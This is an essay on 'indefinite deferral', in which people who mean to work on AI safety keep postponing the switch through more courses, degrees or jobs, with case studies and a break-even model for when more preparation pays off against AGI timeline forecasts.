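# Indefinite deferral among people who intend to work on AI safety

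## What indefinite deferral is and how to recognise it

Indefinite deferral means postponing work on AI safety under a plan that sets no date or observable condition for starting it. Someone takes another course, enrols for another degree or stays another year in an ordinary job, each time to be better prepared, but the plan doesn't specify how much preparation is enough. Almost all the evidence for this pattern is testimony from advisers about the people who come to them for help, and from some of those people, who describe themselves in public. These accounts describe the pattern in detail but don't show how common it is.

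### The field and its vocabulary

AI safety is the attempt to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, especially catastrophic harm. The technical part is research into making powerful systems behave safely and as their makers intend. It includes alignment, which is getting a system to pursue the goals people meant it to, and interpretability, which is working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, these researchers mostly work as scientists or engineers at AI companies, universities or independent non-profits. Some run experiments on current systems, and others do conceptual and mathematical work on future ones.

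Many people in the field do no research. They draft legislation, advise governments, run the hiring and finances of research groups, organise training, or explain the risks to the public. The field is still small. In *Building the field of AI safety*, 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025.

All of this is direct work, meaning paid or unpaid work whose intended output itself reduces risks from AI. The phrase comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. According to *The career and the community* (2019), many early members took jobs in order to donate because they understood that the movement lacked money above all, but later the message was that direct work was the most valuable path. EA Forum's *Direct work*, a wiki entry on the movement's main discussion site,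 includes jobs in government and at for-profit companies, as well as support roles that make colleagues more productive.

80,000 Hours uses a narrower definition. It reserves "direct" for roles such as research and policy, and treats field-building (recruiting and training people and creating the infrastructure they need) as separate. Its argument for field-building is a good reason to use a wider definition. BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in the field. If the courses made each of those thousand only 10% more likely to join, BlueDot would have added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and it may well be too high, since people who sign up were already interested. At 1%, the seven staff would still have added about ten careers.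 So someone who runs a reading group at their university, or keeps the accounts of a research group, has started working on AI safety, even if they never train a model.

Upskilling is time spent mainly on gaining skills or credentials for later direct work. For technical work, 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) describes it as developing the machine learning and research skills needed for alignment and interpretability. An introductory course is a short programme of guided reading and discussion about the risks from AI. A research fellowship is a programme, often lasting a few months, in which a newcomer does a project under a mentor. EA Forum's *Career capital* defines career capital as the resources that increase the future impact of a person's career, namely skills, connections, credentials and runway. Runway is the number of months a person can live on savings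 without a salary.

### Courses, degrees and one more job

Serial courses are the easiest form of the pattern to spot. Someone finishes an introductory course, and the obvious next step is a more advanced one. Providers encourage this in good faith. AI Safety Fundamentals' page for people who have just finished its introductory course, *Beyond the Intro to Transformative AI course*, offers two further tracks, one technical and one on policy, while adding that other paths exist. In *We do not live by course alone*, the adviser Joe Rogero (2026) says newcomers often ask which course to take next, and he frequently tells them to take none and do something instead. Each course may be good, but finishing it only settles which course comes next.

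Taking further degrees can also become indefinite deferral, although it looks safer because each degree has an end date. The university sets that date. If a person goes from a master's to a doctorate to a postdoctoral post, each time because one more qualification would make them a stronger candidate, their own plan has no end. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* grants that degrees teach reasonably well, that the credential matters for the more competitive posts, and that a student loan can pay for independent study on the side. Its objection is that degrees "take ages" and force students through material they will not need. The guide also suggests that it is sometimes worth starting a PhD without finishing it, but a student can follow that advice only if they have a reason to leave at a particular point.

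The third form, "one more job first", is the hardest to tell apart from a sensible plan. The person wants to become a better engineer, build a reputation or save some money before switching. These are all kinds of career capital, and there is a serious argument for building it first. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) argues that jobs differ enormously in how much good they do, and that career capital is one of the main ways to reach the best of them. Neglecting it to have a little impact now can therefore mean having much less later, especially for young people. If that is right, and for many people it probably is, then "I'm getting a job first" doesn't show whether someone is deferring indefinitely unless they also say what the job is for and when it will end.

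### Why length is a poor measure

Preparation differs from indefinite deferral in having a stopping condition, something the person could observe that would end the preparation. Six months of drifting through textbooks and online lectures may therefore be deferral, while a six-year PhD with a planned next step may not be.

No cut-off in months would do the job, because sensible preparation varies too much. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into safety research from other quantitative fields in less than a year. It also warns that these roles can be very hard to get and that most readers will need to build career capital first. A physicist who needs nine months and a school-leaver who needs nine years can both have perfectly definite plans. (Whether the nine years repay their cost is a separate calculation.)

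The condition has to be observable. "When I'm ready" and "once I have some savings" are not, because no particular event would show that either had been met. "When I have six months' rent in the bank" is observable, and so are "when the course finishes on 30 June" and "when I've reproduced the main result of a published paper and someone who works on the topic has looked at it". An observable condition may still be too strict or irrelevant, but the person will know when they have met it, and friends can ask whether they have.

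Someone who says "I'll start when a fellowship accepts me" is a borderline case. They have named an observable event, so their deferral doesn't strictly meet the definition of indefinite. But a fellowship may never accept them, and without a deadline their wait can last as long as an indefinite one.

People who keep applying and being rejected are not deferring, because they have tried to start. The same is true of someone who could start tomorrow if they could afford to live without a salary. It would be unfair to treat either as reluctant, and advice to stop preparing and apply doesn't help someone who already has thirty rejections. Considering AI safety and deciding to do something else isn't deferral either.

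### An early statement of the problem

Several of these ideas were already circulating in September 2022, when Akash and Thomas Larsen published *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*. Three of the seven mistakes they kept noticing in newcomers concern preparation.

Some people put off contributing ideas of their own because they believe they must first be up to date on the literature. Akash and Larsen recommend writing down naive hypotheses early, partly because nobody needs to have read everything. They also think that reading, besides taking time, makes it harder for many people to come up with certain kinds of new idea, because other people's ways of framing the problem are hard to ignore once absorbed.

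Another is pursuing a proxy goal, something that looks like progress towards the real aim and gradually replaces it. Their example is "skill up in ML" (machine learning). They object only to people who do this without being able to name the subproblem they hope to solve or the particular subskills that would help, and who have no idea how long to spend or "what evidence they should be looking for to tell them to stop". This description is very close to the definition of indefinite deferral.

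The last is spending too long on foundational mathematics and computer science, either through degrees or by trying to work through the long study lists that circulate among alignment researchers. These normally take several years. According to the post, a person can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in about six months to a year. It recommends learning linear algebra, the differentiation part of multivariable calculus, probability theory and basic machine learning very well, and learning anything else as the work requires it.

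Akash and Larsen's post is limited evidence because they report what they noticed, with no counts and no comparison between people who did and didn't fall into the traps. They were also writing specifically about alignment research. Akash, who now posts under another name, later included the post in Orpheus16's *Leveling Up* (2023), a reading list mainly for junior alignment researchers with up to about two years' experience. Someone heading for policy or operations can use the question about stopping evidence, but the list of mathematics and the estimate of six months to a year will be of little use to them.

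The post also warns that avoiding any of these traps can be taken too far, which it calls the law of equal and opposite advice. A person can take the point about foundations so seriously that they never learn the relevant mathematics. The advice on proxy goals includes a similar caution, that someone who insists on a complete account of how their work will reduce risk before they do anything may keep putting off the start and end up doing nothing.

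In a comment under the post, Geoffrey Miller objected that alignment experts tend to assume every newcomer is in their early twenties and has no expertise in anything. He thought people who arrive after a successful career elsewhere were less likely to fall into several of the traps and more likely to fall into others, such as believing that alignment would speed up fivefold if only everyone understood their old field. The traps he expected them to avoid include deferring to authority and assuming that confusion is one's own fault, but none of the three about preparation. So his comment gives no reason to think that a mid-career lawyer or engineer is safe from endless upskilling, though it does suggest that they need less upskilling.

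Guy Raveh made the more damaging objection, which was that important innovations have come from people with a wide and deep education that took years to acquire, and that many researchers who have made interesting contributions to alignment have PhDs. Nobody seems close to solving alignment, so nobody knows whether being able to engage quickly with existing research is worth much. He worried that advice to skip the long education would mostly produce people who resemble the current researchers.

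Raveh seems to have the stronger argument about how long to study. "Near the frontier in six months to a year" is a bold claim that the post does little to support, and being near the frontier of a young field may not be what matters most. But his objection doesn't undermine the point about proxy goals. Someone can choose a long and broad education for the reasons Raveh gives and still know what they expect from it and what would make them leave.

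### Questions that reveal the pattern

The advice on proxy goals suggests two questions, and the way people's plans behave over time suggests two more.

- Which task does this skill serve? "Machine learning" is too broad an answer. "Running evaluations of language models, which is what the team I want to join does" is specific enough that someone on that team could correct it.
- What result would end the preparation? It should be possible to write the answer down in a sentence that another person could check.
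- Has the end moved before? A person who planned to start after the course, then after the fellowship, and now after the master's has a record to look at, and it's a better guide than their present intentions.
- Has the preparation produced anything that others can judge? A write-up, some code, a policy memo or an event would count. Private notes and certificates of attendance mostly don't.

Someone who can't answer the second question is deferring indefinitely, however they answer the others, because that question comes directly from the definition. The other answers are supporting evidence, and each can mislead. People sometimes postpone their end date for good reasons, such as illness, a new child or a real discovery about what the work requires, and a student in the first month of a course shouldn't be expected to have produced anything. The first question deserves more attention than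 it usually gets, because people often prepare for research without asking whether they are most needed there or would be any good at it. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two field-building organisations that fellowships will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 of other kinds. It also describes a policy institute that received thousands of applications for a fellowship, while only a few qualified people applied to help run it. Someone working through a machine learning textbook may already have the skills to help run a fellowship like that.

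### The questions applied to three people

The first example is an invented student who begins a six-year doctorate in machine learning because the team she hopes to join, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, asks for a research record. If she has no paper accepted by the end of her third year, she will leave with a master's degree; otherwise she will apply for jobs in the autumn of her fifth. She can answer all four questions, so her six years of study are not indefinite deferral. If her papers are about testing for dangerous capabilities, she is already doing direct work. In her fifth year, however, she might drop the applications and look for a postdoctoral post because her record "still looks thin". If two hiring managers have told her so, she has changed her plan in response to new information. If nobody has, she has postponed the end of her preparation for no outside reason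 and could easily do so again.

*Prometheus's Shortform* describes a real case. Its pseudonymous writer, Prometheus, had planned since 2015 to work on AI and on what people would later call alignment. Lacking a technical background, Prometheus took a degree in computer science, which is easy to defend because the skill had a purpose and the degree had an end. But Prometheus then put off switching, believing it was necessary to get established and earn enough money first. Prometheus doesn't specify how established or how much money, and remembers thinking there was all the time in the world. Frustration with the delay, rather than a savings target, ended the wait. Prometheus quit a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022 and accepted a grant for a year of study, some seven years after forming the plan. ChatGPT came out two months later and the field filled up.

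Prometheus's memory is coloured by regret, and the belief that moving one year sooner would have made everything radically easier can't be checked. But the account shows quite clearly that the problem changed. Until autumn 2022 it was indefinite deferral of the "one more job" kind. After that, Prometheus did temporary work for an underfunded organisation, reached final interviews at large AI companies, and received rejection emails that mentioned 400 to 700 applications per post. The four questions would have helped in 2019, but they are little help to someone in that later position.

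The replies to Prometheus also include a good example of defending an ordinary job without deferring indefinitely. One commenter argued that most junior people should take technical work in the wider AI industry, preferably on applications, because mentors and funding in safety were scarce and more than half of most people's impact would come over five years later. The commenter thought they should focus mainly on building skills until their timelines (estimates of how long it will be before AI has transformative effects) shorten. That is a condition for ending the preparation, although "timelines shorten" needs a number before anybody could act on it. Others disagreed, and one argued that the best way to learn alignment research is to attempt it. Another reply proposed spending three or four days a week on an ordinary job and the remaining one or two on AI safety, so that people could begin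 direct work without resigning.

The last case is less settled, and probably more typical. Jonny Spicer is a software engineer who came to AI safety through effective altruism and wrote about it in *Jonny Spicer's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he began in 2022. On 24 May 2023, just after a conference, Spicer (2022) wrote that he now planned to try moving to direct work immediately instead of gaining more career capital, as he had originally intended. On 18 June he wrote that AI safety was in practice a low priority for him, although he put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) would lead to catastrophe at about 10%, with very low confidence. He found the gap between that number and his behaviour hard to justify.

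A reader told him to skill up in machine learning, advice an 80,000 Hours adviser had already given him. The next day, 26 days after the post about moving immediately, he explained why he had hesitated. He feared that even with machine learning he wouldn't be a good enough software engineer to get a research engineering job, so part of him wanted to improve as an engineer first. He estimated that studying machine learning would take 200 to 500 hours and said he would struggle to find even 5 hours a week. He also didn't know whether he would enjoy it, thought it might narrow his options, and suspected that his advantage lay elsewhere because so many others were trying the same thing.

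At 5 hours a week, which he had said was more than he could manage, 200 to 500 hours would take 40 to 100 weeks, or between nine months and nearly two years. At 2 hours a week, it would take 100 to 250 weeks, which is close to five years at the upper end. He would start only after he had become a better engineer, and he didn't say how long that would take.

He does well on the first question, since research engineering is a definite job and both skills are useful for it. On the second, he has an estimate of hours for machine learning but no standard for "good enough" as an engineer, so that part of the plan has no end point. The plan had changed within a month, though the May version came straight after an exciting conference and perhaps shouldn't count for much. For output, employers could judge his career at a large technology company, but the thread mentions no AI safety work by him.

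Spicer's doubts about enjoyment and comparative advantage are ordinary grounds for choosing a different path. He also said that there were probably good rebuttals to some of his points, and that he ought to write the pros and cons up properly and get feedback. Only his wish to improve as an engineer first resembles indefinite deferral. It is also the reason he could have checked fairly easily, by applying for research engineering jobs. He would have learned more from an employer's assessment of his engineering than from another year of wondering.

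## When another year of preparation is worth its cost

Preparation uses up working time now in the hope of better work later. The break-even multiple is how many times more productive a period of preparation must make someone to offset the working time it uses. It is simple to calculate, but the inputs are harder to obtain because they are forecasts about AI and the judgements of career advisers, neither of which is backed by experiments.

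### A break-even model

Suppose someone could start direct work today and produce one unit of useful work a year. They have T years before they retire, they leave the field, or AI changes the world so much that their work no longer matters. If they start now, they produce T units.

Suppose they prepare for d years first. Meanwhile they produce a share p of their normal output, which is 0 for someone reading textbooks and perhaps a half for a doctoral student whose papers are useful. Afterwards they start direct work with probability s, since some people who mean to switch never do. If they do start, they are q times as productive for the remaining T − d years. On average, then, preparing first yields pd + sq(T − d) units. It breaks even when that equals T, which gives:

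q = (T − pd) / (s(T − d))

| Useful years left (T) | Years of preparation (d) | Output meanwhile (p) | Chance of starting (s) | Break-even multiple (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.21 |

Someone with ten useful years left who spends two of them studying full-time must become 25% more productive to make up for the lost time, which many beginners could probably manage. If there is a one in five chance that they never start work, they must become 56% more productive. Someone with only four useful years left must become twice as productive, even if they are certain to start.

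The same amount of study has to raise productivity much more to be worthwhile if it is done slowly. Jonny Spicer's upper estimate for learning machine learning is 500 hours, or about three months of full-time study. If he had ten useful years left, the study would need to make him only 2 or 3% more productive to make up for the time it took. If he instead studied two hours a week for nearly five years and did no direct work in the meantime, it would need to make him 1.9 times as productive.

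It's easy to overestimate q. The formula compares a person after preparation with the same person had they spent those years working, and people also improve at work. A graduate who becomes three times as good during a two-year master's might have become twice as good in two years on the job. Relative to working, the master's has then multiplied their output by 1.5, which is the value of q to compare with the table.

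People who spend longer studying mostly give up the work they would have done as beginners. If someone would produce only half the normal output in their first two years, starting now yields nine years' worth of normal output over ten years. Two years of study then break even if, in each of the remaining eight years, the person produces about 1.13 times as much as a colleague with two years' experience.

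### One more year, again

Someone who has already prepared and is considering one more year can do the same sum with d = 1. Suppose useful work ends on a fixed date. With ten years remaining, another year of preparation has to make them 10/9, or 1.11, times as effective to break even. With five years remaining the multiple is 1.25, with three it is 1.5, and with two it is 2. A person who has ten years remaining and gets 12% better with every year of study should study for one year and stop, because the second year would need a gain of 12.5%.

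Nobody knows when the period of useful work will end, though, and the calculation changes if it could end at any time. Suppose the period has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, meaning the rate at which it tends to end, given that it hasn't ended yet. Someone who starts now would get ten years of useful work on average. Someone who waits a year has about a 90.5% chance of finding the period still open, and if it is, they would also get ten years on average, because a constant hazard doesn't depend on how much time has passed. To make up for the delay, the extra year of preparation must make their work 1/0.905, or about 1.105, times as useful.

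The required multiple stays at 1.105 every year, so by this calculation a person who gets 12% better every year should study forever and never do any work. That is absurd, and in practice retirement would change the result, but it explains how somebody can make a reasonable decision to prepare for another year, repeat it ten times and produce nothing. Under a constant hazard, the person should stop only when another year of study would add less than 10.5%. If the first year adds 30%, the second 15% and the third 8%, they should stop after two. They would need to notice that the gains were shrinking, which is hard without output that other people can judge.

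Renewal also affects s. Suppose each year of waiting carries a 10% chance that the person settles into another life and never switches. This works exactly like an additional hazard, raising the required multiple from 1.105 to 1.23 a year. After five renewals, the chance of ever starting falls to 59%. People tend to set s at 1 when they do this calculation for themselves, but anyone who has already moved their start date twice has some evidence that it is lower.

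### A six-year PhD

Alex Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, did a version of this calculation for doctorates in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. Lawsen started from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when AGI would arrive, for which the forecasters' median was July 2027. Lawsen warned against treating a median as a prediction, since they gave 2027 itself only a 7% chance. They put 9% on the question having already resolved, 41% on AGI arriving after January 2029, then about six years away, and 11% on it not arriving before 2050.

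Suppose that work done after AGI is worthless and someone delays their career by six years. In 9% of cases it is already too late, so only the other 91% matter. The delay ends before AGI arrives in 41% of all cases, so the delayed career keeps 41/91 of its value, or about 45%. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it makes the person a bit more than twice as effective.

That sum ignores how many years of work each scenario allows, which is what the break-even formula measures. If AGI arrives in February 2029, the new PhD has about a month to be useful, and if it arrives in 2049, they have two decades, yet both scenarios count the same towards the 41. Drawing a smooth curve through the percentages Lawsen quotes and adding up the working years before 2050 gives 55 to 60%, so the required multiple is nearer 1.7 than 2.2, though the exact number depends on how one draws the curve.

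Lawsen didn't want anyone to take the 45% literally either. He thought such forecasts were so unreliable that people should spread their probabilities more widely than the Metaculus forecasters did. His larger objection was to treating a PhD as six years without useful work. He saw it as closer to an entry-level research job, although the first year or two of an American programme can look like more school. As an example, he pointed to a paper that Collin Burns produced in the second year of his doctorate. In the formula, this means that p is well above 0. Lawsen added that some careers require a PhD, or nearly do, so people who skip it have to take a different path and will probably spend the first couple of years learning the basics anyway.

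He also listed reasons for caution. A student may not get to work on anything relevant to alignment, and working on the most advanced models is harder in academia than at a company. Many paths don't require a PhD, so he thought it looked like a mistake to start one before checking whether it was possible to go straight into the work. Above all, people differ enormously in how well a PhD suits them, and he expected this to matter more than any forecast.

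Others are less keen on the PhD as training. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* argues that people learn fastest from quick feedback, while doctoral projects run for months or years and students may see their supervisor once a week. It says a PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and suggests direct work instead for anyone who mainly wants skills or credibility. A commenter on Lawsen's post, jacquesthibs, skipped the PhD partly for the money and became an independent researcher. He thought the freedom to learn only what alignment needed was worth it, but said he needed much more initiative to develop research skills and that his lack of prestige might hinder some plans.

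The strongest reply to Lawsen came on 31 March 2023 from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. He agreed about personal fit and that PhDs are partly useful research. But he objected that the 45% figure depends on the assumption that a year of work is worth the same whenever it happens before AGI.

Todd argued that earlier work is worth more, partly because the AI safety community is growing. He thought it was probably growing by at least 40% a year and, if timelines were short, would still be growing by 10 to 20% or more when the danger arrived. People recruited a year earlier have an extra year to recruit others, so doing a year of community-building one year earlier makes it 10 to 20% more valuable. He concluded that a year of labour now is worth 3 to 10 times a year of labour in ten years.

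The range is a little generous. Growth of 10% a year compounds to a factor of 2.6 over ten years, and growth of 20% to a factor of 6.2. Reaching a factor of 10 takes an average of 26% a year. That is possible if growth starts at 40% and slows gradually, and the field grew roughly 50% a year between 2017 and 2025. But the argument is about community-building, and it doesn't show that an interpretability researcher loses value at the same rate.

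Todd's other reason does apply to research. Some work has to be done in sequence because each result is the starting point for the next, so 100 people working for one year would achieve far less than 10 people working for ten. He didn't quantify this effect. He also thought people should act as if timelines were shorter than they believe, since the community can do more if AI comes soon. For example, if short, medium and long timelines were equally likely, it might be best for 70% of people to plan for short timelines and 15% for each of the others.

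These effects could be large. If the growth effect fully applied to a PhD student's later work, the multiple for a six-year delay would rise from 2.2 to about 3.9 with 10% annual growth and 6.6 with 20%.

Lawsen answered the next day that he had left out a lot besides growth, and that much of it favored later work. Work after AGI probably isn't worthless. Someone who does a PhD loses the most junior years of their career, whereas Todd's community-building example assumed the work would be equally good whenever it was done. People working just before AGI will know much better what it looks like. Experienced research leads may also become more valuable as the field grows, because most newcomers are junior and need direction. Todd conceded that he should have mentioned the reasons later work could be worth more.

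Lawsen was less sure whether flexibility favors starting a PhD. Leaving a PhD is easier than starting one, so a student whose timelines shorten can leave. But if the student's timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, it's too late. Someone who planned for short timelines and finds that there is more time can still go back and study.

Tristan Cook objected more simply that Lawsen hadn't shown what his title claims. Cook argued that most timeline estimates had become shorter in the preceding years, so fewer people should probably be doing PhDs, and those who do should be better suited to them. Lawsen replied that he doubted the right number had changed much, and that he didn't think it sensible to start by deciding how many people a community needs in each role.

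Cook seems right about the title. In the table, having twenty useful years left instead of ten lowers the multiple for a six-year doctorate with no useful output from 2.5 to 1.43. Making half the doctorate useful, with ten years left, lowers it to 1.75. The number of useful years left therefore matters at least as much as what the student works on. Lawsen's practical advice still holds, because a person can find out quite a lot about a particular supervisor but very little about when AGI will arrive.

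### The case for long preparation

The idea that people should prepare before working on a problem has a respectable history. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, asked when work on preventing human extinction and comparable catastrophes does the most good. He gave one large reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take, so someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that others would have solved it anyway.

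Three kinds of work are exceptions because their benefits last or multiply: changing the direction of a whole effort, improving one's own abilities, and recruiting people or raising money. A degree is worth more early in a career because there is more time to use it. Ord also considered what he called serial depth, meaning that some research has to begin well in advance because it needs many stages in succession. Todd later made this point against Lawsen. Ord was least certain about serial depth, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

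Ord's rough estimate was that specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction had ten times as much. He therefore advised spending the next decade mainly on growth and direction. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so he assumed that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away.

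That decade is now over. If Ord's reasoning was sound in 2014, it favours direct work much more today, because researchers can now study the systems they want to make safe. He expected the best career advice to shift from recruitment to flexible resources and finally to specialist technical work. When the EA Forum promoted the essay again twelve years after the Global Priorities Project published it, readers were still arguing about whether the movement should have spent more of the decade on funding, influence and general expertise.

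In *The career and the community*, Richard Ngo argued that most young people in effective altruism should spend the first few years of their careers, and possibly longer, building career capital outside its organisations. A new graduate costs an employer money and takes up a supervisor's time, and Ngo guessed, in what he called a "very uninformed" estimate, that a graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit. An outside career gives people contacts the movement lacks, and after a couple of years they can tell whether they have any prospect of reaching a position of real influence. If they don't, they can still apply for direct work with what they've learned.

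By then, Ngo thought, they might plausibly be more than ten times as valuable as they were as graduates, though he was very unsure of this too. If he's right, the case for preparing looks overwhelming for someone with forty useful years left. Ten years of preparation would break even if it made them 1.33 times as valuable, so a tenfold gain would justify it even if only one person in seven came back. With twelve useful years left, the same preparation would have to make them 6 times as valuable to break even, and a tenfold gain would justify it only if at least 60% came back.

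But the tenfold advantage is over a new graduate, and the right comparison is with someone who spent those ten years doing direct work. That person would also be far better than a new graduate, and perhaps better at the particular job than the person who had been away. Ngo didn't estimate the gap between the two. It's probably large for someone who becomes a senior official and small for someone who becomes a slightly more experienced programmer. Ngo himself warned that many people keep building career capital without ever using it for their real goals.

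Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) makes the newest version of the case, which doesn't depend on AI being far away. Ord argued that experts disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that no reasonable person can settle on a narrow range of years. His own median is 2038, with an 80% chance that the date falls between 3 and 100 years from now. Plans should therefore make sense across the whole range.

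He used the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at roughly one in five, so the book would keep 80% of its value. He also listed completing a PhD, making a major career change, and founding an organisation or a field of research as things that take several years to produce results. If someone's best option took five to ten years to produce results, he guessed that it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for timelines, because a best option is often several times better than the next one.

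Ord accepted the point Todd had raised three years earlier, that AI safety probably has fewer people working on it now than it will later. This makes present work more valuable, and in some cases that matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He also insisted that his argument was no excuse to slack off. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), he favoured a portfolio in which different people specialise in different time horizons, and rejected the blanket advice to take only projects that produce results within a year or two.

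This argument is a good reason for some people to prepare at length, but it also appeals to people who simply prefer studying. Ord, writing with government ministers in mind, said that uncertainty about the date doesn't entitle anyone to believe whichever credible date suits them. If a student plans for 2040 because somebody ought to, they should be able to say what they could do by then that they couldn't do by 2030.

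### Todd's three timelines

Todd's advice in 2026 was more urgent. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published that May, he described three scenarios. In the first, AI companies get an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop yielding gains or become too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

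Todd thought most people shouldn't act as if the short scenario were true, though some argue that everyone should because the world would be least prepared for it. A student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be 10 or even 100 times as able to help as a fresh graduate. So a young person may do better to bet on the middle scenario and accept the risk of being too late. Someone already established can concentrate on the short scenario because they have less to gain from more preparation.

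Todd combined the two considerations as a pair of curves. A person's ability to help rises over time, while the leverage of each person's work falls as more people and money arrive. He said the best year for impact is where the curves cross. Strictly, the best time is when the percentage growth in ability no longer exceeds the percentage decline in leverage and the chance of being in time together. The same rule determines when to stop preparing under a constant hazard.

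The horizon in this advice extends past the arrival of AGI. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast episode from the same month, Todd said that what matters is which years offer the best opportunities for impact. These are probably the years just before and after AGI, and if the change is slow, there may be important things to do for another 10 or 15 years. He thought everyone should plan over at least five or ten years. Ord sets an earlier horizon, and in the Wiblin interview he called transformative AI the "deadline for getting impact done by". On Todd's view, T is somewhat larger than the forecasts suggest, so another year of preparation takes up a smaller share of it.

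Todd also estimated that a person who spends a year becoming 20% more productive would make up for the lost time in roughly four or five years, so the year is worthwhile even with a five-year horizon. By the formula, this is slightly too optimistic, because one year of preparation followed by four at 1.2 yields 4.8 units, against 5 for starting immediately. Breaking even takes six years, or five if the person gets at least a fifth of a normal year's work done while preparing. The error is small, and Todd added that people can often raise their impact by much more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

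His own history mildly supports starting early. In about 2016 he published a short call for people to work on AI, but he kept building effective altruism, which suited his skills better. Many of those who followed the advice built their career capital through direct work and now hold senior posts in the main non-profits, safety teams and governments. He told 80,000 Hours that he almost wishes he had followed it himself. This is only his impression of the people who stayed, and he is less likely to have heard about those who moved in 2016 and got nowhere.

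### How far the forecasts disagree

All of this depends on T, and the people who have thought hardest about it disagree, partly because they are forecasting different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | AI research and development automated | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead forecaster of the short-timelines camp | AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
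| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the speed of scientific progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Clark's figure comes from Qureshi (2026), who also reports that forecasters with good track records told Todd that automated AI research had about a 10% chance of beginning during 2026. The others come from Ord's essay. *Reflections on AI Timelines* (2026), written in the spring, lists Kokotajlo's forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Ord quotes an even earlier forecast from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI resembling a country of geniuses might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030.

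Under Lawsen's method, these numbers lead to different decisions. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 63% chance that AI of that standard will arrive before the next American presidential term ends in January 2033. A programme of nearly seven years that began in March 2026 would therefore keep 37% of its value and need a multiple of 2.7. Ord's own numbers leave 80% after five years and 50% after about twelve, so the same programme would need a multiple between 1.25 and 2, closer to 1.25. If the programme offered a gain of 80%, a multiple of 1.8, it would be worthwhile for someone who agrees with Ord but not for someone who agrees with Kokotajlo.

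Forecasts also change. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* originally gave a median of 2027, three years ahead. In February 2026, over a year later, its author moved the median to the end of 2029, nearly four years ahead. Anyone who redid the break-even calculation with each new forecast would have found another year of preparation no harder to justify than the first time.

The long tail in nearly all these forecasts has a similar effect. In the figures Lawsen used, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, averages about 14% until January 2029 and about 6% from then until 2050. So if someone waited until 2029 without seeing AGI and still believed those figures, a smaller gain than before would be enough to justify each further year of study. This reasoning about AI may be sound, but it means that someone who keeps deferring can't rely on forecasts to end the deferral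 and will need an exit date.

### Skills that lose value

The formula treats q as permanent, but AI systems may take over the task that someone has spent two years learning. Suppose a person has ten useful years left, and two years of study would make them 50% more productive. They would produce 12 units of work in the remaining eight years, compared with 10 if they had started at once. But if the advantage disappears after three years of work because AI can do that part of the job for everybody, they would produce only 9.5 units, less than if they had skipped the study.

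Todd expects this to happen unevenly and then fast. In his illustration, AI can do 0.5% of a job in the first year, which is hardly noticeable, and improves eightfold each year. It can do 4% in the second year, which people notice but don't think matters much, 32% in the third, and practically everything in the fourth. Someone who begins a long course in the second year would see little reason to worry about what they were learning.

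Partial automation can also make a skill worth more. Software engineers who direct AI agents told Todd that they felt busier, because agents produce code faster than people can review it. Judging code has become a more valuable skill, and typing it out a less valuable one. Todd thinks skills close to AI development will mostly rise in value until something close to full AGI arrives, so he wouldn't advise engineers who want to help that they should leave for a safer trade.

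Todd looks for four features in a skill worth building. It should be hard to automate completely, and it should become more useful as AI improves. People should want much more of what it produces, which is truer of software than of annual accounts. It should also take others a long time to learn. He didn't derive these labour-market rules from AI safety jobs, but they fit those jobs reasonably well. Managing a research team, judging whether an experiment shows what it seems to show, and earning officials' trust all fit the criteria well, while fluency in a particular programming library fits them badly. On SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, in July 2026, he described the aim as following a moving bottleneck, which implies repeated short periods of learning throughout a career rather than one long period at the start.

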